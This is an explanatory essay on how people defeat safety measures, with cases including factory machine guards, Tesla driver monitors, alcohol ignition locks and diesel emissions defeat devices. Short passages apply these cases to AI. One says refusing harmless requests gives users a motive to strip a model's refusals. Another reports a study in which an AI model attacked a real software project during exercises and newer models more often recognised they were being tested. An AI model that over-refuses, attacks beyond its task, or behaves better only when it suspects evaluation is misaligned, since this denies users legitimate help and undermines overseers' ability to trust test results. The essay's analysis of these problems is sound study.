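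Employers have a motive too, because they get the extra output. In almost 60 per cent of the 202 cases the firm tolerated the defeat, and in about 14 per cent it expected operators to work that way. The penalties for tolerating a defeat can be severe. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine from which somebody had removed a light barrier. The management had tolerated the removal, and a court imposed a prison sentence and a fine. Such a case comes to court only after somebody has died. Until then, as DGUV points out, a firm that tolerates a defeated guard has no reason to complain to the manufacturer, which then sees no reason to improve the next model.

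### Scoring the incentive to defeat a guard

The insurers' research institute developed a method for finding a badly designed guard before anybody disables it. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains how it works. Somebody who knows the machine takes one safeguard at a time and does the following:

1. List every task that people carry out at the machine, from first start-up to troubleshooting.
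2. For each task, ask whether the operating mode in use is permitted for it, and whether people can do it at all without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive is high and the scoring of that task ends.
3. Otherwise, imagine the machine without the safeguard and rate each benefit to the worker as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). The version in Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster by a maker of safety equipment, includes speed, visibility, precision, physical effort and avoidance of interruptions.
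4. If there is at least one + or ++, the incentive is "present". If there is none, it is low.
5. Give the safeguard the score of its worst task.

Here is an invented example, a milling machine with an interlocked door, a small window and no set-up mode:

| Task | Mode permitted? | Possible without defeat? | Benefits of defeat | Incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic machining | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
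| Changing the workpiece | Yes | Yes | Speed + | Present |
| Finding a fault | Yes | Yes | Visibility ++, fewer interruptions + | Present |
| Aligning a tool while it moves | Yes | No | Not scored | High |

The door scores high even if the machine spends nearly all its time on automatic machining, where the door causes no trouble. Under this method, assessors cannot average scores across tasks, because workers often leave a guard defeated after the awkward job is over, as they did in 69 per cent of the cases in 2006.

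Suppose the manufacturer now adds a slow set-up mode with an enabling device and fits a larger window. Workers can align the tool without defeating the door, but the reduced speed slows them somewhat, so that task gets a + for speed. The window removes the ++ for visibility, but fault-finding still involves interruptions. The door's overall score drops from high to present.

The score is coarse, since one slight benefit and ten clear ones both count as "present". It also measures only B. DGUV says the score can't predict whether people will defeat a guard, because that also depends on how much the guard bothers them and what the company allows. The same guide says the probability of defeat is directly proportional to the benefit. The 2006 study couldn't establish this, because its inspectors examined no machines with intact guards for comparison. A high score is easier to interpret, because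 it means somebody can't do part of the job properly with the guard working. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* says firms must not operate such machines.

### Removing the motive first

ISO 14119 incorporates this kind of assessment. The 2024 edition calls the relevant clause "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". In the previous edition, ISO (2013), the heading was "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices", and in an amendment to the edition before that, ISO (2007) mentioned in a note that alternative operating modes could remove the temptation. The new heading caught up with the procedure, though, because Pilz's flow chart, which predates the 2024 edition, already has this order:

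1. Meet the basic requirements for the interlock.
2. Check whether anybody has an incentive to defeat it. If not, stop there.
3. If so, remove or reduce the incentive by changing the design or adding an operating mode.
4. If that is impossible, make defeat harder.

The fourth step includes fastening the actuator permanently, hiding the switch and using coded actuators, which work only with a matching switch. ISO counts a code as high-level if it has more than 1,000 variations, so a spare actuator from another machine is unlikely to work. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) adds detection, in which the machine's control system checks whether the guard's signals are plausible. For example, it would be suspicious if a door appeared to stay shut all day while workers kept changing the workpiece.

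Removing the motive to defeat a guard matters more than making the guard harder to defeat. Suppose a guard slows a worker by two minutes a day and takes 12 minutes to defeat. The worker recovers that time after six working days. If the designer makes defeat take ten times as long, the worker recovers the two hours after 60 working days, or about three months, on a machine that Otto expects to last 20 years or more. If the designer instead eliminates the two-minute delay, defeating the guard saves no time.

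How hard a guard is to defeat still matters when the motive is weak. DGUV's *Risikobeurteilung von Maschinen und Anlagen* (2019), a guide for designers, warns that people may defeat a guard even for a small benefit if doing so takes little time or material. But ISO 14119 addresses only foreseeable methods that use readily available objects, such as coins, adhesive tape, screwdrivers and spare actuators. It is not meant to stop a determined person with specialist equipment.

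No trial has compared machines designed in this order with machines that are only hard to tamper with. Safety staff don't entirely share the standard's priorities. In the later survey, 53.5 per cent chose safeguards that are harder to defeat as an especially effective measure, and 41.5 per cent chose safeguards that are easier to use. The most common choice, at 72.4 per cent, was intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part.

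Adding an operating mode also doesn't guarantee that workers will leave the guard in place. In the 2006 study, only 30 to 40 per cent of the machines on which people had defeated a guard for automatic running or setting up had no safe way of doing the work. The others had a safe way, but people defeated the guard anyway, which KANBrief attributes mainly to poor visibility and a slow pace of work.

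European manufacturers have a legal reason to follow the standard. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026) shows that Europe adopted the 2024 text unchanged and, in June 2026, added an annex linking it to the EU's Machinery Directive. Following the standard is voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a machine that complies is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

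If the factory evidence carries over to AI, a model that declines harmless requests will give people with no bad intentions a reason to remove its refusals, and fewer of them will do so if it declines only dangerous requests. A set-up mode satisfies a machine setter because the setter wants to align the tool and does not want to put a hand near the cutter. But someone who removes a model's refusals to get help with a crime wants what the safeguard blocks, and a developer cannot remove that motive by making the safeguard more convenient.

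## Driver monitors and breath-test locks that can be fooled

A spare actuator can fool a factory guard, and driver monitors in cars have a harder version of the same problem. A sensor could in principle check whether the guard's door is shut, but no sensor on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, so carmakers measure something that usually accompanies attention.

### Turning force as a stand-in for attention

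Driver monitors are used in partial automation systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer within a lane and keep a set distance from the car in front. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. For years Autopilot checked this with a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. The driver had to move the wheel slightly before the sensor would register a hand (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*).

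The check depends on two assumptions, that a turning force comes from a hand and that a driver with a hand on the wheel is watching the road. Either can be wrong, so the monitor makes two kinds of error:

| | Slight turning force on the wheel | No turning force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver is watching the road | No warning (correct) | False alarm |
| Driver is not watching | No warning (missed) | Warning (correct) |

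A weight on the steering wheel supplies the turning force continuously, so the warning stays off whatever the driver does. Drivers can do this without any knowledge of the car's software. Just Auto reported that one owner used an orange.

Refusal training also relies on a proxy, because a chat model can see the wording of a request but not the user's purpose. It may therefore refuse a harmless question because it sounds alarming, or answer a harmful one that is worded innocently.

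### The Autopilot Buddy

The "nag reduction device" that NHTSA acted against in June 2018 was called the Autopilot Buddy. It clamped onto the wheel with magnets and cost $199, according to Fleishman (2018, *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs*). The seller's website carried disclaimers, including one that the product was for track use only.

NHTSA had authority over the product because such accessories count as motor vehicle equipment. Its cease-and-desist letter gave the company ten days to certify that it had complied. The website stopped taking orders from US residents on the day NHTSA announced the letter, but kept offering the device to customers abroad.

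The letter dealt with one seller, and knock-offs persisted, as Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) recounts. NHTSA could make a polished product harder to buy, but it could do little to raise the cost of defeat, C in the inequality, when a piece of fruit would also work. The chance of getting caught hardly changed either, because a weight on a steering wheel is hard to see from outside the car.

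The weakness may have been avoidable. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Safety Defeat Device Only Works On U.S. Market Teslas* describes an investigation by The Drive, a car magazine, which found that the devices on sale did not work on Teslas built for markets outside the U.S. If that is right, Tesla was already making cars that these products could not fool.

### Drivers who learned the timing

People can also satisfy a torque sensor without buying anything. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands, the car's display and the road ahead.

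When the sensor detected no turning force for a while, Autopilot began a sequence of warnings:

1. The display showed a grey icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message asking for a slight turning force. There was no sound.
2. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a short tone sounded.
3. Two short tones followed.
4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip.

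Drivers could end the warning sequence by nudging the steering wheel or turning a scroll wheel on it. In 3 per cent of the warnings, they nudged the steering wheel with a knee or another body part.

The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, 98 per cent of which stopped at the first stage. Where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was already on the wheel in 52 per cent of first-stage warnings. Those drivers were obeying the hands-on rule but not pushing hard enough for the sensor to detect them. Like the seat-belt interlock's malfunctions, such false alarms bother people who are complying. They also teach a bad lesson, because people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that, as IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*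 (2024).

The drivers' behaviour changed over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

At 60 miles an hour, the week 4 rate works out to about one warning every three minutes. In the seconds around first-stage warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a warning stopped.

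Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. A quick nudge produced the signal the sensor measured, and they could then go back to using a phone or eating.

Escalated warnings, which indicate long lapses, still fell by 64 per cent, and long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. The researchers did not measure crash risk, so it is unclear whether the fall in long lapses made up for the rise in short ones. They also analysed only the time around the warnings, so the rise in distraction may not apply to whole trips. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and all 14 were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

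A companion study of 29 people driving Volvos suggests that the problem isn't limited to Tesla. These drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with partial automation on than when driving unassisted. One group drove after Volvo had updated its attention reminders and was still distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system. The researchers had recruited that group differently, so comparing it with the other drivers doesn't show whether the update helped.

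### Why a lockout differs from a warning

A driver can answer a warning by nudging the wheel, but a lockout takes away Autopilot, the feature the driver was enjoying. In terms of the inequality, the lockout is a penalty F that the car imposes without a police officer, and a driver who ignores every alarm is likely to incur it.

Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. That driver responded faster as the month went on, and lockouts became rarer across the group. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter prolonged misuse, which is plausible but depends heavily on one driver's data. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during a trip after it had locked them out. They may have missed the message or not understood it.

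Drivers seem to tolerate lockouts better than car buyers tolerated the 1974 seat-belt interlock. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of systems from Tesla, Cadillac and Nissan. A slim majority of the Tesla and Cadillac owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But once the purpose of lockouts was explained, most respondents agreed that one would make them feel safer. An attentive driver rarely encounters a lockout, whereas the seat-belt interlock affected every driver at every start.

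### Crashes and the 2023 recall

In an early investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA identified no safety-related defect trend. The agency noted that Tesla monitored the driver's hands and had added a lockout for drivers who ignored the warnings. It reached a different conclusion in a later, much larger investigation.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. In 109 cases, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it in 59 of these cases, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

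The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria and crashed anyway. This is stronger evidence against the torque sensor than drivers' use of steering-wheel weights to fool it, because it means that steering torque could fail as a sign of attention even when the monitor was working as designed. It doesn't show how often that happened, because the investigators started from crashes and did not count the trips on which a warning brought a driver's attention back in time.

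Autopilot's steering made the problem worse. The monitor required a slight turning force on the wheel, but turning it too firmly switched off the automatic steering. In 111 of the crashes, the driver appeared to have switched it off by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering assistance when the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA judged that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, which the monitor was supposed to encourage.

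In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. The fix was a software update with five parts:

- an optional setting that makes an accidental override of the steering more obvious
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available
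- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

By January 2026, 98.8 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA said it was investigating whether the update worked and had already found 20 crashes in cars that had it. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's test centre could find no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Owners also had to turn on the optional setting themselves, and could turn it off again while driving.

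### Cameras and the tricks against them

A camera pointed at the driver's face measures attention more directly than a torque sensor does. Tesla's Autopilot has used one since 2021, although the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied did not use it to monitor drivers. In May 2024, Electrek (2024) reported an update that made the camera the main monitor for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that can also obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires the driver's supervision.

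Not Tesla App's *Tesla Releases FSD v12.4* reports that the car goes back to checking the steering wheel when the camera's view is inconclusive. Some fallback is necessary because cameras have trouble with darkness and sunglasses, but a driver who blocks the camera may then face only the older, weaker test.

Tesla has also tried to detect steering-wheel weights. A weight's steady pull on one side of the wheel probably differs from the uneven pressure of a hand. Jalopnik's *Teslas Can Now Reportedly Detect Cheat Devices That Allow Hands-Free Driving* describes a software version that could identify some of these weights, switch Autopilot off and record a strike against the driver. The strike penalises the use of a weight, whereas a warning to touch the wheel can be satisfied by the weight itself.

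By June 2026, sellers on Chinese e-commerce sites were offering small plastic heads that a cabin camera could mistake for an attentive driver. The heads sold for $20 to $50 and were marketed as dashboard decorations. Electrek relays a report that one owner drove for 30 minutes without an alert. Like the check it replaced, the camera relies on a stand-in for attention, in this case the appearance of a face turned towards the road. Checking for natural movement would make it harder to fool, though some sellers already offered screens with blinking eyes.

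Some owners publicise their success in fooling driver monitors. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of people sleeping, gaming and working on laptops, including one whose maker boasted of beating the eye-tracking camera. NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. These videos show that monitoring sometimes fails, but not how often, and a sleeping driver may not have used any trick.

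*Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) sets out questions the congressman sent to the transportation secretary that September. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's driver monitor with the camera obstructed or the driver in sunglasses or a hat, and what findings would count as a safety defect. He also objected to a message Tesla reportedly showed to drivers it had detected as drowsy, encouraging them to stay focused with Full Self-Driving.

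Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NHTSA had two investigations of Full Self-Driving open at the time. One covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. The other covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations and crashes, so neither is chiefly about people who fool the monitor.

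A better sensor also doesn't remove the motive to defeat it, because a driver who believes the car can drive itself will see little point in a monitor. In IIHS's 2022 survey, 53 per cent of people who used Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's system. Super Cruise had a camera that checked whether the driver was looking at the road, but it also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to a song.

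### Breath-test locks

An alcohol ignition lock stops a car from starting until somebody blows into it with almost no alcohol on their breath. Courts and licensing authorities require many people convicted of drink-driving to have one. These drivers have a strong motive to defeat the lock, because it stops them from driving home after drinking.

The basic breath test relies on a stand-in as well. It measures alcohol in one breath before the trip, and what matters is whether the person at the wheel is sober throughout. Modern locks therefore come with several additions:

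| Way around a simple breath test | Addition |
| --- | --- |
| A sober friend provides the breath | A camera photographs whoever blows |
| The driver drinks after starting the car | The device demands further tests at irregular intervals during the trip |
| Somebody disconnects or bypasses the device | A log records loss of power and starts without a test |
| The driver ignores a failed test | The log goes to an outside supervisor, who can extend the requirement or withdraw the licence |

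A breath-test lock does not cut the engine when a driver fails a test during a trip, since stopping a car in traffic could cause a crash. It records the failure, and many models also set off the horn or lights. A technician downloads the log at regular service visits and reports violations to the authority overseeing the lock. That authority can take away the right to drive, much as the developer of a hosted AI model can withdraw access. A Tesla's driver monitor can suspend Autopilot for a week, but the driver can still use the car.

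The log misses some evasion because it can't record trips in a borrowed car. Counts of new drink-driving offences include those trips, but only when the police catch the driver. Beck, Rauch, Baker and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, used this measure in a randomised trial in Maryland. They assigned 1,387 repeat offenders either to a lock programme or to the usual treatment. In the first year, 2.4 per cent of the lock group committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, compared with 6.7 per cent of the usual-treatment group.

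That is a reduction of about 65 per cent, and other studies found similar effects. Elder, Voas, Beirness and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, reviewed 15 studies and found that rearrests fell by a median of 67 per cent while the lock was installed. Most of those studies were not randomised, so offenders who accepted a lock may have been more cautious than those who did not. The Maryland trial is less open to that objection.

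After the locks were removed, rearrest rates in the reviewed studies returned to roughly those of the comparison groups. The locks had prevented drunk trips without changing the drinking or the wish to drive. In a second randomised trial in Maryland, however, some of the benefit lasted. *Effects of Administrative Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Rauch, Ahlin, Zador and colleagues, 2011) reports 36 per cent fewer repeat offences during two years with the restriction and 26 per cent fewer in the two years after it ended.

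Elder and colleagues observe that only a small proportion of offenders take part in breath-test lock programmes, which limits the programmes' effect on crashes. Some offenders would rather serve out a licence suspension, and a suspended driver can still drive a car that has no lock.

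## Emissions controls defeated by makers and by owners

A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel gives the car the one signal it checks for. Volkswagen defeated the US government's emissions test in a similar way, with diesel cars that ran their pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. Owners of diesel pickups have defeated the same kind of equipment more directly, by removing it.

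### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

A laboratory emissions test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds so that results are comparable across cars. This also makes the test easy to recognise, because a car that follows the schedule while nobody steers is almost certainly on a dynamometer. According to EPA's notice of violation, the inputs to Volkswagen's software included speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

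During normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and fine particles, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reported a week after the scandal broke that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million US cars.

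Volkswagen's motive resembled that of many owners. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* explains that a diesel's computer must sometimes sacrifice performance or efficiency to keep emissions down. A car that can detect the test has to make that sacrifice only in the laboratory. Contag, Li and colleagues, who analysed the code, write in *How They Did It* that cheating was possible because the test was standardised and regulators measured tailpipe emissions without seeing the software.

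Measuring emissions on the road got around both. In a study for the ICCT, researchers at West Virginia University put portable gas analysers in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of NOx, although the same cars passed on a dynamometer. California's regulator ran further tests and pressed the company for an explanation until it admitted the deception. California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that EPA had issued its notice on 18 September 2015 and that both agencies had opened investigations. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*.

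The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. The University of Michigan reports that about 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the standard. These results caused much less outrage, partly because the manufacturers claimed that the law exempted their devices, which they had not hidden. A gap between laboratory and road emissions is good evidence that something weakens the controls, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

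Outsiders can narrow down the cause without reading any code. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to look for an inappropriate change in how the engine's software runs the emissions controls. The paper demonstrates the method on Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

### The Cummins trucks

Cummins supplied the diesel engines for Ram 2500 and 3500 pickups. EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement* describes software in 630,000 of these trucks, from model years 2013 to 2019, that turned the emission controls fully on during compliance tests and reduced them during normal driving. Those trucks and about 330,000 later ones also contained auxiliary emission control devices that Cummins had not disclosed when it applied for certification.

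EPA found the defeat devices in its own laboratory in 2018, so laboratory testing can expose one, but only if it includes conditions that the software doesn't treat as a test. Shortly after the Volkswagen notice, EPA had told carmakers that it would add driving cycles of its own choosing, which probably helped.

Under the settlement, announced in January 2024, Cummins pays $1.675 billion in penalties, including a $1.642 billion civil penalty that is the largest in Clean Air Act history. The recall and projects to offset the extra pollution cost roughly another $326 million. Cummins must replace the software in at least 85 per cent of the recalled trucks within three years or pay more.

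The penalty works out to about $2,660 for each truck with a defeat device, compared with $198 per product for Performance Diesel, which sold devices to owners. The total penalty is also about 30 times the total civil penalties from EPA's 2020–2023 campaign against such sellers.

### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model that notices a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an investigation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had attacked a real software project during a security exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, and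 its written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent. Two newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked in 0.3 and 0 per cent of runs, but newer Claude models also suspected a test of their conduct much more often. The institute therefore cannot say whether they are better behaved or just better at noticing tests. Volkswagen wrote code to recognise the test, whereas a model can learn to do so in training without anybody intending it. Evaluators face a similar difficulty in both cases, because a good result in a recognisable test is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

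### Why diesel owners remove the controls

A modern diesel pickup has several emission controls. One system sends part of the exhaust back through the engine to reduce the NOx that forms there. A filter traps soot. A catalyst breaks down most of the remaining NOx using diesel exhaust fluid, which the owner has to keep buying. An onboard diagnostic system monitors these controls and turns on the "check engine" light when something is wrong. The catalyst also has a mild interlock: the truck's computer cuts the engine's power if the exhaust fluid runs out.

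EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) gives the main reasons owners remove emissions controls. Some want to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

Repair costs cannot be the whole explanation. About half of the trucks in EPA's data were three years old or less when their owners removed the controls, and over 85 per cent were eight or less. If people mostly removed worn-out equipment to avoid replacing it, the trucks would tend to be older. The ages are approximate, because EPA compared each sale date with the average model year of the trucks the product fitted. A work truck can also cover a lot of miles in three years. But the pattern suggests that many owners wanted something they could not get with a working emissions system.

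### From workshop job to nationwide product

A mechanic can cut out a soot filter and fit a hollow pipe in its place. That might be enough on an old truck, but a modern truck's diagnostic system would detect the missing part. According to the EPA, removing the emissions controls from a diesel almost always requires new software too.

A delete tune is software that reprograms the engine and overrides the diagnostic system, so the truck runs without its emissions controls and no warning light comes on. Writing a tune for each kind of engine takes considerable skill, but a buyer needs only the file and a device to load it. EPA knew of 57 delete product lines from 32 manufacturers. Invoices showed sales of delete parts in all 50 states and in about 83 per cent of US counties.

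Some sellers disabled trucks' monitoring software remotely. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*, describes one business that charged up to $4,500 a truck and took in $4.3 million over two years, which implies at least 950 trucks. The owner, who worked from home, received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, less than 1 per cent of the revenue.

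Software costs almost nothing to duplicate, but delete tunes were still expensive because the sellers restricted copying. Typically a buyer had to supply the truck's identification number to unlock the file, which then worked only on that truck. Anyone can pass on cracked software, so there is no such price to deter people with a weak motive.

By November 2020, EPA had resolved more than 70 civil cases against the trade in defeat devices, covering over a million devices. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* also reports 17 criminal cases completed from fiscal year 2020 through 2023, with a total of 54 months of incarceration, and a complaint against eBay.

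It is unclear whether this reduced tampering. Seth Gerhart, an analyst who worked on the evaluation, says in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* that 16 of the 25 targets due in fiscal year 2021 were either unmet or too vague to measure. When asked for evidence of success, the official in charge pointed out that defeat devices had become less visible in online search engines. That could mean fewer people were buying them, or that sellers had found less public ways to advertise.

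### How EPA counted the deleted trucks

EPA's 2020 estimate is that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups since 2009. Nobody inspected the trucks. EPA worked from sales records obtained in its investigations, as follows:

1. Investigators listed every delete product line they knew of and looked for sales data. They had figures from the manufacturer for 18 lines and figures from distributors for 27. For the other 12 they had none.
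2. They counted each tune sold as one truck, because of the lock on the file.
3. Distributors' records covered only part of a product's sales, so EPA assumed that they covered 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on how many other distributors offered the product. If a distributor had sold 1,000 tunes and EPA assumed 50 per cent coverage, it counted 2,000 trucks.
4. It divided the total by the number of diesel pickups registered in 2016.

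The third step matters a great deal:

| | Recorded sales only | Including estimated missing sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks with controls removed | 352,109 | 557,478 |
| Share of diesel pickups from model year 2003 or newer | 9% | 15% |
| Share of all diesel pickups | 6% | 10% |
| Excess NOx over the trucks' remaining lives | 347,867 tons | 570,423 tons |

The widely quoted figure of 15 per cent is based on the second column and leaves out trucks from before 2003, most of which had no such controls to remove. The assumption about missing sales accounts for more than a third of the 557,478 trucks.

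EPA estimated the excess pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by the miles each would still drive and by the difference in emissions per mile with and without controls. Where possible, it used dynamometer tests, in which trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx and 15 to 40 times as much soot and other particles. The estimate averages about one ton of excess NOx per truck. That is plausible, because a truck without controls emits roughly 8 to 10 grams a mile and would have to drive about 100,000 miles to emit an extra ton.

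Removing emissions controls does the most damage on the trucks with the best controls. Trucks with a catalyst that uses exhaust fluid to reduce NOx made up 37 per cent of those with controls removed but produced 58 per cent of the excess NOx. Over their lifetimes, all the trucks with controls removed would add as much pollution as another 9 million trucks with working controls.

EPA says its figure is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. The figure omits the 12 product lines without sales data, vehicles other than heavier pickups, and trucks whose owners kept the emissions hardware but changed the software, a change that can triple NOx on its own. Parts of the industry also kept their dealings out of their business records. Gerhart cites an estimate that the true share could be as high as 40 per cent of all diesel trucks, but it came from one EPA employee.

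Some errors could make EPA's estimate too high. A buyer might never install a tune, and EPA compared 11 years of sales with the trucks registered in a single year. The omissions are probably larger than these errors, so "at least several hundred thousand" is a safer estimate than any percentage.

### Fuel switching and the end of leaded petrol

Inspectors for EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) found that 18 per cent of 2,499 vehicles had at least one emissions control that somebody had clearly removed or disabled. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985) reported a share of 22 per cent in a later survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities.

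The rise may not be real. In 1979, inspectors classed another 46.5 per cent of the vehicles as "arguably tampered", meaning they had damage that may have been deliberate. That category fell to 29 per cent in the later survey. If inspectors had become more willing to call doubtful cases tampering, the number of clear cases would have risen without any change in owners' behaviour.

The later survey also found that 14 per cent of the vehicles were running on leaded petrol although they were designed for unleaded. Regulators called this fuel switching. Lead coats a catalytic converter and stops it from working, so a driver could ruin the converter without touching it. GAO's *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) had already warned that the practice would substantially increase pollution if it became widespread.

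Carmakers tried to keep leaded petrol out of cars that required unleaded by fitting a restrictor, a narrow opening in the fuel inlet that admitted the nozzle of an unleaded pump but not the wider leaded one. Drivers could get past it with a funnel or by enlarging the hole. They usually did so because leaded petrol was cheaper, which saved them a few cents per gallon at every fill-up.

Fuel switching ended because leaded petrol became unavailable. The US government cut the permitted lead content sharply in the mid-1980s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Even a car with an enlarged fuel inlet could then be filled only with unleaded petrol, so nobody had to repair the inlet, catch the driver or invent a better restrictor. Other kinds of tampering continued, since the ban did not stop owners from modifying their cars for more power.

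### Does inspection work?

State inspections require every owner to bring their vehicle to someone who could notice a missing part. EPA estimated that owners had deleted the emissions controls on 18.6 per cent of diesel pickups in North Dakota, the highest share of any state, and on 1.8 per cent in California, the lowest. At the national rate, California would have had about 46,000 trucks with deleted controls instead of the estimated 8,859. Green Car Reports attributes the low rates to routine inspection and testing.

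The full list of states only partly supports that. New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, which also test emissions, were at 5.6 to 7.3 per cent, below the national 9.5. But Vermont and Maine were both at 13.5 per cent and New Hampshire was at 12.7, although all three required yearly vehicle inspections at the time. Arkansas, with no regular inspection, was at 7.4 per cent, the same as Connecticut, which tests emissions every two years.

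An inspection of brakes and lights may not reveal a missing soot filter, so what inspectors examine, and on which trucks, probably matters more than whether a state inspects at all. California added diesels to its testing programme in 2010. It also regulates aftermarket parts more strictly than other states, which may have discouraged sellers from shipping there. The state figures come from invoices in 18 enforcement cases, so they partly reflect where the companies in those cases had customers.

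In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Mechanics Fail on Smog Test, Study Finds* described an audit for EPA that tested California's inspectors by sending 1,000 vehicles with known tampering to inspection stations around the state. Diesels were exempt from inspection at the time.

| Tampered part | Share that mechanics found |
| --- | --- |
| Air injection system | 59% |
| Catalytic converter | 43% |
| Evaporative control system | 29% |
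| Pollution control valve | 24% |
| Exhaust gas recirculation | 22% |
| Fuel inlet restrictor | 13% |

John Grow, the head of the state's automotive repair bureau, blamed poor training more than dishonesty. His bureau planned to start penalising stations directly for missed tampering, because complaints through prosecutors often took 15 months.

A 43 per cent detection rate is poor for a single inspection, but California inspected most cars every two years. If each inspection had an independent 43 per cent chance of finding a tampered converter, three inspections would find it 81 per cent of the time. For a fuel restrictor, at 13 per cent per inspection, the figure would be only 34 per cent. Inspections of the same car are not independent, though, because an owner who has passed once can return to the same lenient mechanic.

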